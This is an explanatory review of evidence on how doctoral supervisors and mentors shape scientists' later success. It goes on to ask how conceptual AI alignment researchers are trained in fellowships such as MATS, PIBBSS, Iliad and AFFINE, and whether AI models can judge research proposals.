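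A better test is whether laureates have more laureates among their academic relatives than other scientists do. Chariker, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis of mentor–mentee relationships*, checked this in an academic family tree of 57,831 people, including 402 laureates. They compared the real tree with a thousand copies in which the Nobel Prizes were assigned at random. Laureates had more laureates among their academic ancestors, descendants and close relatives than chance would explain.

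The clustering doesn't show that the supervisors taught their students anything, though. Zuckerman found that most of the laureates had chosen their supervisors carefully and were later just as careful in choosing their own students. Usually neither supervisor nor student had won the prize when they chose each other, so they must have recognised each other's ability in some other way.

Suppose 100 students start doctorates in the same year, and ten of them will do outstanding work whoever supervises them. One professor takes ten students, and she spots talent well enough that five of them come from the outstanding ten. Half of her students will do outstanding work, compared with five of the other 90, or about 6 per cent. Her students will be nine times as likely as the others to do outstanding work, even if she teaches them nothing.

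A supervisor's fame could also help students without improving their research. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, the sociologist Robert Merton recalled that Zuckerman's laureates had repeatedly said that eminent scientists get too much credit. Past laureates can also nominate their former students for the Nobel Prize. According to *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, there are more scientific prizes than before, but a fairly small network of elite scientists and their protégés has won an increasing share.

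Patent data have the same problem. Delgado and Murray's *Faculty as catalysts for training new inventors* reports that 4 per cent of doctoral students in science and engineering at 25 leading American universities filed a first patent during their studies, compared with 23 per cent among students of the most prolific inventors. But students who want to invent presumably look for supervisors who do, and many of these first patents were filed jointly with the supervisor.

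### The mathematicians dismissed in 1933

To separate the effect of teaching from that of selection, researchers need teacher quality to change for reasons unrelated to the students. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) examines such a change in Nazi Germany. In April 1933 the new government passed a law expelling Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which employed most professors. By the end of 1934, German universities had lost 41 of their 224 mathematics professors.

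The losses were uneven. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematicians and the University of Berlin five of its 13, while many departments lost nobody. When the Nazi education minister asked David Hilbert how mathematics in Göttingen was doing without its Jews, Hilbert answered that there was "really none any more". The mathematicians who left were also unusually good, and later researchers cited their work about four times as often as that of the colleagues who stayed.

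Waldinger measured each professor's quality by citations to the professor's articles published in leading journals between 1925 and 1932. A mathematician with two articles, one cited ten times over the next 50 years and the other six times, would score 16 divided by eight years, or 2. A department's quality was the average score of its professors, so it fell when a highly cited professor left and rose when a little-cited one did.

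Waldinger then followed all 690 people who received a doctorate in mathematics from a German university between 1923 and 1938. Put simply, he took the change in students' results after 1933 at departments that lost professors, such as Göttingen, and subtracted the change over the same years at departments without dismissals. Göttingen had always attracted excellent students, but this cancels out because it affects the department's results both before and after 1933. Nazi policies that affected all students also cancel out. The difference should be the effect of losing the professors, provided that the two groups of departments would otherwise have developed alike and the best students did not move elsewhere.

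The table shows the estimated effect of raising a department's quality by one standard deviation, next to the average for all 690 students.

| Outcome | Average for all students | Effect of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any later work cited | 30% | +16 percentage points |
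| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects were large and lasted for decades. Excluding Jewish students, whom the Nazis also persecuted, from the analysis did not change them. According to Times Higher Education, Waldinger also ruled out the explanation that the remaining professors had too many students each. He could separate the effect of faculty quality from that of faculty numbers because some departments lost professors who were below the department's average, which raised quality while numbers fell.

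It is less clear that the students had lost good supervision in particular. Waldinger averaged over whole departments, and students at Göttingen also attended lectures and seminars and talked to each other. A student whose supervisor fled abroad halfway through a dissertation might have struggled even with an equally good replacement. Waldinger mentions that good departments give students "superior skills and contacts", and the results don't separate the two. A letter from a famous mathematician could help a student get a professorship even if he had taught the student little. Contacts seem less likely to explain why mathematicians were still citing a student's papers decades later, although people do read well-placed colleagues' work more.

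### Supervisors who had not yet won a prize

In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (2020), Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi tried to isolate what a supervisor passes on. They combined academic family trees with publication records for 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, whose careers fell between 1960 and 2017. Most of the mentors were doctoral supervisors.

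Ma and colleagues compared supervisors who later won a major prize with others who had looked equally good to students choosing a supervisor. They matched the supervisors on 11 attributes, including their field, the rank of their university, how much they published, how often others cited them and how many students they had. The match had to hold each year until the prize. They reasoned that similar supervisors would attract similar students. They took the later prize as a sign that the winner already had an unusual skill in doing and presenting research, which students could not have known about when they chose.

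Protégés of the future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize themselves. Adjusting for other differences reduced this to 2.1 times, with a margin of error from about 1.5 to 2.9. After adjustment, they were 1.4 times as likely to be elected to the US National Academy of Sciences, which is only just distinguishable from no effect. The adjustments may have gone too far, because they included how often other scientists cited the protégé's work, which a good supervisor might have increased.

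Ma and colleagues did not observe tacit knowledge being passed on but inferred it, partly by elimination. Protégés of future prizewinners did better the more their topics differed from their supervisor's and the smaller the share of their papers they had written with her. If the supervisor had mainly given them expertise in a promising topic, those who stayed with that topic should have done best. Ma and colleagues concluded that the students had probably learned something they could use on any topic, such as how to select a problem, frame a question or answer a referee. Brian Uzzi called it the "special sauce" in an interview for Kellogg Insight's *What’s the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?* (2020).

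Roberta Sinatra, who studies social systems using large datasets, told Chemistry World that the controls were impressive and that the results made sense if "hidden know-how" passes from mentor to protégé. But independent protégés may have done best for other reasons. If a researcher writes four papers with her supervisor and then leaves research, he has co-authored all her work. If she stays and reaches 200 papers, those four make up 2 per cent, and she has had decades to drift away from his topic. So independence may partly be a result of success. Prize committees may also find it hard to credit someone for work she did with a better-known scientist. These figures therefore don't show that a first-year student should ignore her supervisor's suggestions for a topic.

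The matching is also imperfect. Supervisors with identical publication records can have very different reputations among people who know them, and a well-informed student might have heard which one had more interesting ideas. Ma and colleagues checked that the two groups of protégés got first jobs at similarly ranked universities and, in a sample, had similar IQs. But the students got those jobs after years of supervision, so the similarity in jobs can't show that the two groups were equally able when they started.

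For about ten years after their doctorates, the future prizewinners' protégés did worse than the protégés of supervisors who never won, averaging 28 citations a year compared with 37. Then they overtook them. Uzzi thought this was because solid, uncontroversial work is easier to publish, while the best ideas take time to mature. If so, researchers who followed students for only five years would have concluded that the future prizewinners were the worse supervisors. However, students who already liked risky problems may have sought out supervisors who liked them too, which would produce the same slow start even if the supervisors didn't teach research taste.

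The supervisor's prize may also have helped the protégés later. To test this, Ma and colleagues looked separately at protégés who had graduated at least ten years before the prize, and found almost the same advantage. These protégés had time to establish their own reputations first, but a supervisor who becomes famous can still nominate a former student in mid-career. Having a supervisor in the National Academy about doubled a protégé's odds of joining it, but raised the odds of winning a prize by only about half. Because existing members elect new ones, this difference is consistent with members favouring their own former students, though there may be more innocent explanations.

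### Who teaches the student in a laboratory?

Citations and prizes are only indirect measures of what a student learns in a given year. Feldon, Litson and colleagues (2019) measured research skill more directly in *Postdocs’ Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students’ Skill Development*. They recruited 336 students who began doctorates in biology at 53 American universities in 2014. Each year for four years, they asked the students to submit something they had recently written alone about their own research, such as a draft paper or a dissertation proposal. Two raters who did not know whose writing it was scored it on 12 skills, including setting up a testable hypothesis, choosing the right experimental controls, considering other explanations for a finding and admitting the study's limitations.

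About 35 per cent of students improved steadily over the four years, 13 per cent got worse and then recovered, and the rest stayed level or declined slightly.

In the students' second year, once they had settled in a laboratory, Feldon and colleagues asked them which of its members took part in each of ten activities, such as discussing current ideas in the field or designing experiments. They also asked about students' relations with academic staff. Nothing the supervisor did predicted whether a student's skills grew. But students were more likely to improve steadily if postdocs (researchers who have recently finished their doctorates) took part in the laboratory's discussions. Discussions that included senior doctoral students also predicted improvement between the third and fourth years.

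Feldon and colleagues saw this as support for cascading mentorship, in which the supervisor of a research group guides the postdocs, the postdocs guide the senior students, and the senior students guide the new ones. In interviews with 82 of the students, about half described postdocs as valued mentors or teachers. Postdocs showed them how to do things at the bench, commented on their work, and gave them an idea of what an academic career was like.

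This fits the cognitive apprenticeship claim that learners benefit from seeing people slightly ahead of them. It resembles the result from the Dutch business school, where students were as good as professors at teaching tutorials. Postdocs are also more likely than supervisors to be in the room when an experiment goes wrong.

However, the size of the effect is very uncertain. Feldon and colleagues say that students were over four times as likely to improve steadily when postdocs joined in, but their figure of 4.2 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If 25 per cent of students improve without such postdocs, the odds are 1 to 3. Multiplying them by 4.2 gives 4.2 to 3, or 58 per cent, which is a little over twice as likely. The margin of error on the 4.2 runs from 1.6 to 11.1. The results for single years are even less certain. Only 7 per cent of students, about 20 people, made what the study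 counted as a positive move between the third and fourth years, and by then more than half of the writing scores were missing.

The lack of a result for supervisors is even harder to interpret. The survey recorded whether a supervisor took part in discussions, but not how often or how well. If nearly all supervisors take part, a yes-or-no question can't distinguish the good ones. Supervisors also hire the postdocs and decide how the laboratory runs, so a laboratory where postdocs talk science with new students may have a good supervisor. Keen students may also join livelier laboratories, or notice more of what goes on in them.

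### Why the three studies seem to disagree

Waldinger found that having distinguished teachers matters a great deal, as did Ma and colleagues, but Feldon and colleagues found no sign that supervisors matter. All three results could be right, because they concern different outcomes in different fields.

Suppose a biology student plans an experiment to test whether a certain protein slows the growth of a tumour. A postdoc points out that she has no control group for the solvent she dissolves the protein in. Her next proposal includes one, and Feldon's raters give her a higher score. Her supervisor tells her that the question isn't worth three years of her life, because a positive result would leave the more interesting problem untouched. None of the 12 ratings covers whether a question is worth asking. If the supervisor is right, the benefit of this advice might appear 20 years later as a prize,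 as in Ma's data, but the supervisor might also help her win one by introducing her to the people who award it.

Some evidence from undergraduates also suggests that the benefits of an experienced teacher can take time to appear. Waldinger cites a study by Carrell and West in which students of more senior and experienced teachers did worse in the teacher's own course but better in later mathematics and science courses. The Dutch study found no delayed benefit, but its instructors had little freedom to teach in their own way.

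*Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (Hong, Liu and Ni, 2026), a much larger study, suggests how supervisors' contacts help. It analysed 250,838 pairs of supervisors and doctoral students at 312 American universities. Students of late-career supervisors were more likely than students of early-career supervisors to keep working with the supervisor's collaborators, without the supervisor, after they graduated. In mathematics and computing, their odds of doing so were about 24 per cent higher. Among graduates who found academic jobs in some scientific fields, students of more senior supervisors were also more likely to be hired by highly ranked universities, even when their publication and citation counts were similar.

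In other respects the students of early-career supervisors did better. They published more, received more citations, and were more likely to get an academic job in the first place. Senior supervisors' students scored slightly higher for disruptive research, which later papers tend to cite without citing the work it built on. But this was true only of students whose work was already fairly disruptive, and the difference disappeared once Hong and colleagues controlled for how disruptive the supervisor's own work was. Supervisors may pass on a taste for such research, or students who have the taste may choose supervisors who share it, but this study, like most of this research, can't show which.

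### Does it help to have more of a supervisor's time?

Neither Waldinger nor Ma and colleagues had data on how many hours supervisors spent with their students, so their results are about who the supervisors were rather than how closely they supervised. The evidence on attention is mostly indirect. Ma and colleagues found that protégés did less well if their supervisor had trained more people, which they put down to each student getting less attention. Malmgren (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, found that mathematicians who trained few students produced protégés who went on to train 37 per cent more students than expected. However, the number of students someone trains is a sign of career success but a poor measure of research quality.

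Early-career supervisors also tend to give each student more time, according to earlier research that Hong and colleagues cite. This may be why their students publish more. But these supervisors also need publications to get tenure (a permanent post), so they have a strong reason to involve students in producing them. Feldon and colleagues asked students how accessible and helpful they found the academic staff, and the answers did not predict whether the students' skills would grow.

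Time with a second supervisor may be more useful than extra time with the first. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, studied over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Those who had several doctoral supervisors went on to supervise more students than those who had one. When the supervisors came from very different specialities, it was more common both to supervise many students and to supervise none. Wuestman and colleagues suggested that combining unrelated kinds of expertise usually fails but occasionally leads to something new.

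Researchers also continue to learn from mentors after the doctorate. In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (2018), Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues followed 18,856 biomedical researchers and found that the postdoctoral mentor mattered more for their later success than the doctoral supervisor. They considered whether this was because ambitious people move to more prestigious mentors after their doctorates, but such moves did not predict success. Ambitious people might still choose their postdoctoral mentors better in ways Liénard and colleagues could not measure.

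Of these fields, mathematics is probably the closest to philosophy, because mathematicians also work largely by argument and need no laboratory. Waldinger's study is therefore the most relevant of the three, although mathematicians can usually settle whether a proof works. A philosophy student usually writes her dissertation alone, and her department may have no postdoc working on anything similar. She could get some of the benefits of cascading mentorship from senior doctoral students who read her drafts and argue with her in seminars. But having them in the department might not be enough. In Feldon's study, students did better when postdocs joined in the discussions, but no better merely because their laboratory had postdocs.

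## How are conceptual alignment researchers trained today?

Conceptual alignment researchers work on questions about AI safety that experiments on today's models can't settle. One is how to protect people when AI systems threaten each other. Suppose an AI system runs a city's power supply, and a rival system threatens to cut the power unless the first system pays. A system that always pays invites more threats. Its owners could build it never to give in, but if the rival also refuses to back down, the city will lose power.

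Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist, proposed an answer called surrogate goals. The owners give their system an extra goal, such as protecting a worthless statue, and make this goal as important to it as protecting the power supply. If the statue is slightly easier to destroy, the rival will threaten that instead. The rival has no reason to object because it gets paid as often as before, and the city loses only a statue if the bargaining breaks down.

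This works only if the system responds to threats against the statue exactly as it would have to threats against the power supply, and the rival believes it will. Researchers can prove theorems about when such a change leaves neither side worse off, but they then have to argue about whether the theorems' assumptions fit real AI systems. *Caspar Oesterheld*, a profile published by the training programme MATS, describes conceptual reasoning as reasoning about questions where nobody can verify the answer and argument is the best way to make progress.

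### Where one researcher's ideas came from

*How to do conceptual research*, written up from an interview with Oesterheld in 2024, describes how he arrived at surrogate goals and two other ideas. By then he had spent the equivalent of six months' full-time work, spread over two years, on bargaining between groups with powerful AI. He spent much of this time on narrow projects, such as how moral advocacy in China might affect the bargaining problems people will face. But on most days he also thought about the problem as a whole, on walks or in conversation. He repeatedly thought of values that would help an AI system in bargaining, then worried that this was just another way of being aggressive. The same idea and worry came up again during a conversation with Tobias Baumann, and this time he wondered whether he could make the change in values less bad for the other side.

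The second idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds, came much faster. In a large enough universe, many agents probably reason as you do, so if you act partly to further their values, that is evidence that they are acting partly to further yours. Oesterheld thought of this within about a day of a call with two other researchers on related topics, though the report on it took two years. The idea seemed so obvious to him that he found it hard to say what had led to it.

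For the third idea, he started with the definite question of how to build an agent that follows evidential decision theory. On that theory, the best action is the one you would be most pleased to learn you had taken. He knew of a theory of reasoning that works like a prediction market, so he read what economists had written about those markets. One paper had a clear formal framework, but its method relied on randomisation, so he couldn't use it as it stood. He and Vincent Conitzer looked for a way to adapt it and came up with a mechanism called decision auctions.

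A student could learn from the third case as Schoenfeld's students learned from his post-mortems, because the steps are visible. Oesterheld found a neighbouring literature, borrowed its framework and looked for the part that did not fit. The first case is harder to copy. He says that going back over familiar arguments usually leads nowhere, and he does not explain how to tell which attempts will succeed.

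These are memories of particular occasions, which people can report more reliably than general methods. His views about what mattered are less reliable, because he was explaining three successes and had no failures to compare them with. Still, two of the three ideas came during or soon after conversations with other researchers, and the first took longer than most training programmes.

### What mentors ask for

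MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is a research fellowship in Berkeley and London that covers most kinds of AI safety work. Its Theory track includes AI welfare and agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what it is to have goals and act on them. Abram Demski, a mentor in the track, studies when a reasoner with limited computing power should come to trust another. He expects an applicant's fit to be roughly proportional to "philosophical skill times mathematical skill".

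Multiplying the two skills means that a weakness in either greatly lowers the product. If each skill were scored out of ten, someone with a nine and a one would get nine, while someone with two fives would get 25. Demski thinks that a philosopher without mathematics would struggle to produce or check proofs, and that a mathematician without philosophy might not see which assumptions and theorems are interesting. Seeing which ones are interesting is a large part of research taste.

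### The programmes in late 2026

Three other organisations run programmes for people who want to do theoretical work. PrincInt, formerly called PIBBSS, still uses the old name for its fellowship, which brings researchers from fields such as philosophy, neuroscience and evolutionary biology into AI safety (PIBBSS, 2026). Iliad (2026) runs mentored fellowships in applied mathematics for alignment and a taught course called the Iliad Intensive. AFFINE held its first month-long seminar on alignment theory in 2026. Dashes in the table mark missing figures.

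| Programme | Length | Participants | Time with a mentor | Applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks | 120 in summer 2026 | At least an hour a week | 5.7% |
| PIBBSS | About 3 months | About 20 | A dedicated mentor, hours vary | — |
| Iliad Fellowship | 11 to 14 weeks | — | Individual mentoring | — |
| Iliad Intensive | 4 weeks | 16 in April 2026 | Taught all day | 40% |
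| AFFINE | 1 month | 30 | Occasional one-to-one talks | — |

According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 got offers. Of the 687 who expressed interest in the Theory track, 36 (5.2 per cent) got offers, so at most about 29 per cent of all offers were for theory. The share is probably lower, because applicants could choose several tracks and 107 of the 126 people who got offers had chosen the Empirical track. The share for conceptual work is smaller still, since the Theory track also includes the mathematics of how neural networks learn.

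MATS's *Autumn 2026* programme ran for ten weeks and ended on 4 December. Fellows normally worked 40 hours a week on a project of their own and could expect to spend at least one of those hours with their mentor. Most also met weekly with a research manager, a staff member who helps fellows plan and get unstuck. The programme included workshops and seminars. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan halfway through and present their work at the end.

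Mentors give very different amounts of time each week. In Demski's stream, each fellow gets a one-hour individual meeting and a two-hour group meeting. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group in Berkeley, get at least an hour of mentoring and often two or three, and typically spend a quarter of their time working with other researchers or learning about their work. A mentor who studies how intelligent agents model and threaten one another is in the office and free for discussion about two days a week. The AI welfare stream meets online for an hour.

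A fellow who meets a mentor for the minimum of one hour a week gets ten hours of mentoring over a ten-week fellowship. But in January 2026, MATS reported that about three-quarters of fellows stay on for a funded extension of six to twelve months. A new MATS Residency lasts six months to two years, which is closer to the time Oesterheld needed for surrogate goals.

The current PIBBSS fellowship began in Cape Town in November and runs until February. It is mainly for people who have a doctorate or are working towards one. Fellows begin and end with a retreat, share an office that holds regular talks, and present their projects at a symposium. The share of conceptual work has varied. The PIBBSS review of 2024 lists 12 projects. Two were mainly philosophical, one on consciousness in language models and one on what drives minds to pursue goals, and at least two others were mathematical theory.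 The organisers noticed that projects focused more on present-day AI systems than in 2023, and wanted a better balance.

Iliad's Intensive is more like a university course. Students attend from ten until six on weekdays, with about six and a half hours of learning and a new topic each day. In April 2026 it admitted 16 of 40 applicants. Iliad said in its *Announcing* post for its autumn programmes that it would select on estimated mathematical strength, so a philosopher without much mathematics would probably do better to apply elsewhere. One option is the six-month AI Sentience Scholars programme, which has ten scholars and 13 mentors according to Neuromatch's *2026 AI Sentience Scholars Cohort*. However, its subject is consciousness and ethics, which is related to alignment but separate from it.

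AFFINE had the least structure. Its organisers describe a composite day in which a participant hears a talk about problems with expected utility theory, asks a mentor about research methods, and gets drawn into an argument at a whiteboard on the way to read some papers. The organisers told participants not to try to produce anything during the month. At first the participants did not believe them and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted.

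### How much of this is cognitive apprenticeship?

The fellowships rely mainly on coaching. The fellow works on a problem for a week, and the mentor then comments on the work. As in an Oxford tutorial, the mentor usually sees only the results.

How much modelling fellows see depends on the mentor. A mentor who is around two days a week has time to attempt an unfamiliar problem aloud and get stuck in front of the fellows. This is much less likely in a single weekly hour about the fellow's own project. In their own descriptions, the programmes promise guidance and feedback, but none promises that fellows will watch an expert think through a problem.

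None of the fellowships has a routine like Oxford's weekly essay. A MATS fellow writes one research plan in about three months, while an Oxford student writes and defends an essay every week or so. A new essay question each week would leave a fellow less time for research, but it would give her mentor many more chances to question her judgement. Demski's stream has regular group critique, but not every stream has a group meeting. Elsewhere, group critique happens at talks, symposia and whiteboards.

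AFFINE makes the most use of articulation. Participants used an app to offer one another explanations of particular topics, and the organisers say people learned mostly from their peers. But a participant who has misunderstood an argument may pass the mistake on to several others, and the expert best placed to notice it isn't present.

### What seven mentors found missing

*Qualities that alignment mentors value in junior researchers* reports a MATS contractor's interviews with seven people who had mentored there, mostly about the summer and autumn of 2022. The contractor asked open questions, such as what had made their most promising fellows stand out, and the mentors often talked about motivation and social skills. They said many fellows lost heart when their first one or two ideas failed, wasted time struggling alone, or hardly spoke to others in the programme. The best fellows kept going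 without a clear direction and found people who could help them. Mentors also wished fellows could explain more briefly what they had done and where they were stuck, because meetings were short.

Mentors also valued "strong and concrete models" of AI safety, meaning a detailed understanding of what could go wrong and why. They disagreed about how people acquire this. Some thought it took long, independent thought. Others thought it came from trying to solve problems and talking to people who already had it, and one said nothing could replace working closely with such a mentor. Several thought fellows read too little, which suggests that some of what the fellows lacked was already written down.

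Readers who commented on the interviews doubted that the mentors had been entirely frank. It is awkward to say that the best fellows were cleverer, and "resourcefulness" may be a polite way of saying it. The interviewer replied that mentors could have made the point acceptably by praising someone's judgement or research taste, but rarely did. But mentors may take taste for granted, or find it harder to describe than a fellow's habit of giving up. Nisbett and Wilson's subjects also gave reasons that sounded plausible. Nobody checked whether the qualities these mentors named predicted which fellows later did good work.

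The mentors' circumstances may have shaped their answers. In MATS's *Summer 2022* programme, seven mentors had 31 fellows between them. A mentor with four or five fellows and a job elsewhere has good reason to value fellows who get help from other people. Some of the seven also worked on large language models and wanted fellows skilled with them, so their answers are not specifically about conceptual research.

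### Refine's attempt to train original thinkers

In 2022 the AI safety company Conjecture ran a three-month programme called Refine, which was meant to produce conceptual researchers with "radically different agendas". Its organiser thought that existing mentors drew newcomers into a few established lines of research, so participants had no individual mentors. They developed their own ideas with a little teaching and a lot of feedback.

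None of the five participants met that standard, according to Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, written a few weeks after the programme ended. Two were following their own ideas, but these were not radically different from existing ones. One was still working out an agenda, one had found a useful way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. Together they had published about 25 posts, and all said they would highly recommend the programme.

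The organiser blamed recruitment first. Refine had advertised on websites and discussion groups where people already cared about AI risk, so it was unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. It had also accepted people who lacked at least one trait that independent research demands, such as the ability to cope with its emotional and financial strain.

Third, the organiser would in hindsight have started with a quick tour of the field, explicit exercises, and practice at finding holes in existing accounts of the alignment problem. Instead, the sessions mostly consisted of discussing the organiser's ideas and commenting on the participants'. Participants came to understand the problem well, but only late on, and until then much of the feedback went into translating their ideas into a form relevant to alignment. This fits the experiments in which students learned more from an explanation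 combined with their own attempts than from either alone.

Five people are too few to show that original thinking can't be taught, and a few weeks is a very short time to wait for results. In Ma and colleagues' study, the protégés of future prizewinners were behind for about ten years. Refine also had no comparison group, so the same five people might have done no better with mentors. The organiser came to doubt the goal itself, arguing that training people to have new ideas delays finding out what alignment requires.

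### Are there enough mentors?

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, has said that producing a researcher often takes an apprenticeship with scarce mentors, which includes "illegible knowledge transfer". AFFINE's organisers agree that there are too few good mentors, and add that having a mentor discourages the independence they want. Their own seminar, however, had 19 permanent or visiting mentors for 30 participants.

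The figures in the table come from MATS's pages on summer 2022, *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The number of mentors has grown much faster than the number of fellows. In 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors, about twice as many as took part. Any shortage is therefore of mentors whom MATS considers good enough, or of hours that the best ones can spare. Mentors are still scarce compared with the number of people who want training, with about 22 applicants for each mentor in summer 2026. These totals cover every kind of AI safety work, and mentors could be even scarcer in conceptual research because it has few experienced people.

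### What alumni do afterwards

In December 2026 MATS reported that 75 per cent of its alumni from before that year were working in AI alignment, transparency and security. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reported an earlier survey in which 78 per cent of 72 respondents were working on alignment. Only 46 per cent of alumni had answered, so the share among all alumni could have been from 36 to 90 per cent, depending on what the others were doing. About a quarter of the respondents said that MATS had brought a publication forward by at least a month, and 8 per cent said that it had made one much better.

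Other programmes have published less. PIBBSS says its more than 73 alumni include people now at AI companies, universities and government institutes, but doesn't give proportions. In 2024, six of eight PIBBSS mentors rated their fellows' results at seven out of ten or higher. AFFINE's participants gave it 9.1 out of ten when asked whether they would recommend it, but its organisers admit they can't measure what they were trying to achieve.

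Placement figures can't show how much anyone learned, because these programmes choose people who are likely to succeed. Mentors at MATS rank the applicants they want, and Kidd has said many of those rejected are already very proficient. If 70 per cent of fellows would have found work in the field anyway, a placement rate of 75 per cent means the programme made a difference to one fellow in 20. If only 20 per cent would have, it made a difference to more than half. It would be fairer to compare fellows with the 63 people whom mentors ranked for summer 2026 but who ended up on the waiting list, although mentors preferred the fellows.

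A programme can also help people get jobs without improving their reasoning. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 credited the programme with improving their research or technical skill, which was the most common answer. But a stronger résumé, professional contacts and a mentor's reference got 75 mentions combined. New researchers may need these benefits to keep working, but neither the benefits nor employment is evidence of better judgement. A survey would have counted Oesterheld as working in the field whether he was studying moral advocacy in China or coming up with the idea of surrogate goals.

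## What does the evidence suggest for training conceptual alignment researchers?

A mathematics supervisor who doubts a student's theorem can go through the proof. If a step fails, both of them can see it, and over the years the supervisor learns which of her hunches to trust. A mentor in conceptual alignment research often has no such check. If a fellow comes up with something like Oesterheld's surrogate goals, the mentor can check the theorems, but whether the idea would protect anyone depends on how future AI systems bargain, and nobody may know that for years. When a fellow picks up the mentor's taste, neither of them can easily tell whether it is good judgement or confident guesswork.

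### When is a mentor's taste worth copying?

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had both studied expert intuition, Kahneman its errors and Klein its successes, such as fire commanders sensing that a floor is about to collapse. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The work must contain regular patterns, so that the same signs usually come before the same outcomes, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Fire commanders and nurses often meet both conditions, while stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is right, because people without any skill can feel just as sure.

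Kahneman and Klein also noticed that the same professional can be skilled at one task and unskilled at another, so a fellow should ask which of a mentor's judgements have had feedback. A mentor learns fairly quickly whether a definition has a counterexample, whether someone has already published an idea, and whether a fellow can finish a project in ten weeks. She gets almost no feedback on whether a line of research will make powerful AI safer. She also learns within days whether other researchers find an argument convincing, but that mostly trains her to predict their reactions, and a whole field can be wrong about an argument.

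Feedback can mislead, too. Kahneman and Klein retold the story of a physician who was remarkably good at predicting which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was probably infecting them. Similarly, if a mentor steers every fellow away from a topic, none of them will make progress on it, and she might take that as evidence that she was right.

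One way to reduce the problem is to ask mentors to judge arguments instead of conclusions. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) maintains that arguments are easier to evaluate than conclusions, especially next to other arguments on the same question. For example, nobody can settle whether utilitarianism is true, but people on both sides can agree that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is irrelevant if the author was discussing only finite cases.

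One argument in their collection claims to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It concludes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this objection between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise only reports what someone believes. They gave between 0.95 and 1 to the objection that the second premise contains a hidden "ought", since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Both objections concern the central claim, so a fellow who compared them would see that an objection can address something important and still be weak.

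The raters were colleagues, so their agreement may partly reflect a shared outlook. Still, a mentor is more likely to be reliable when judging an objection like this than when judging which project a fellow should spend a year on.

### How often do experienced researchers agree about projects?

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten AI safety researchers to judge 135 experiment proposals that an AI model had written. The researchers had between six months and four years of experience, and some came from MATS. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

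Before the discussions, researchers who compared the same two proposals preferred the same one 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49 per cent across all the revised judgements. Agreement reached 68 per cent only when researchers said after discussion that they were strongly confident.

To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues used only these strongly confident judgements, and only where the researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimated that other researchers would agree with the chosen judgement on these pairs 77 per cent of the time. These were unusually clear cases, so if a fellow asks two mentors to choose between two ordinary ideas, the mentors may agree little more often than chance.

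That could be too pessimistic. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and some proposals were outside their specialities. A mentor who has worked with a fellow for weeks knows far more about the project. But the proposals were for experiments, and conceptual projects are probably harder to judge.

Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 37 per cent of cases, someone had misread the proposal, the text was confusing, it was unclear how closely the proposal had to answer the question, or someone did not know about earlier work. In another 23 per cent, the researchers had different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would work. In 21 per cent, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of progress differently. Mentors could explain much of this, so a fellow who hears only "I don't find this promising"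 is missing information.

### Could an AI system be the mentor?

Baig and colleagues then gave the 92 pairs to AI models. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60 per cent of the time, and no other model clearly beat chance. Even some of the best models on general tests of AI agents, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the test is weak evidence of which model is better. Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up with the researchers. Fable 5 already reached 69 per cent when the two proposals answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how well each one answered it.

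A reader commenting on *TASTE* pointed out that the researchers, unlike the models, had discussed their judgements. One author conceded that it might be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. The researchers' preferences are also only opinions, so a model that disagreed with them could have been right.

Models seem to be better at judging arguments than at choosing between research proposals. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper et al., 2026) describes an index that combines three tests. In the most heavily weighted test, models rate objections like those to the argument about Aunt Dahlia. The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 out of 100 on the index, where the highest realistic score is about 91 because human ratings are inconsistent. Yet Opus 5 was near chance at choosing between research proposals. The two scores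 are on different scales and can't be compared directly, but assessing a stated argument and choosing a project may be quite different skills.

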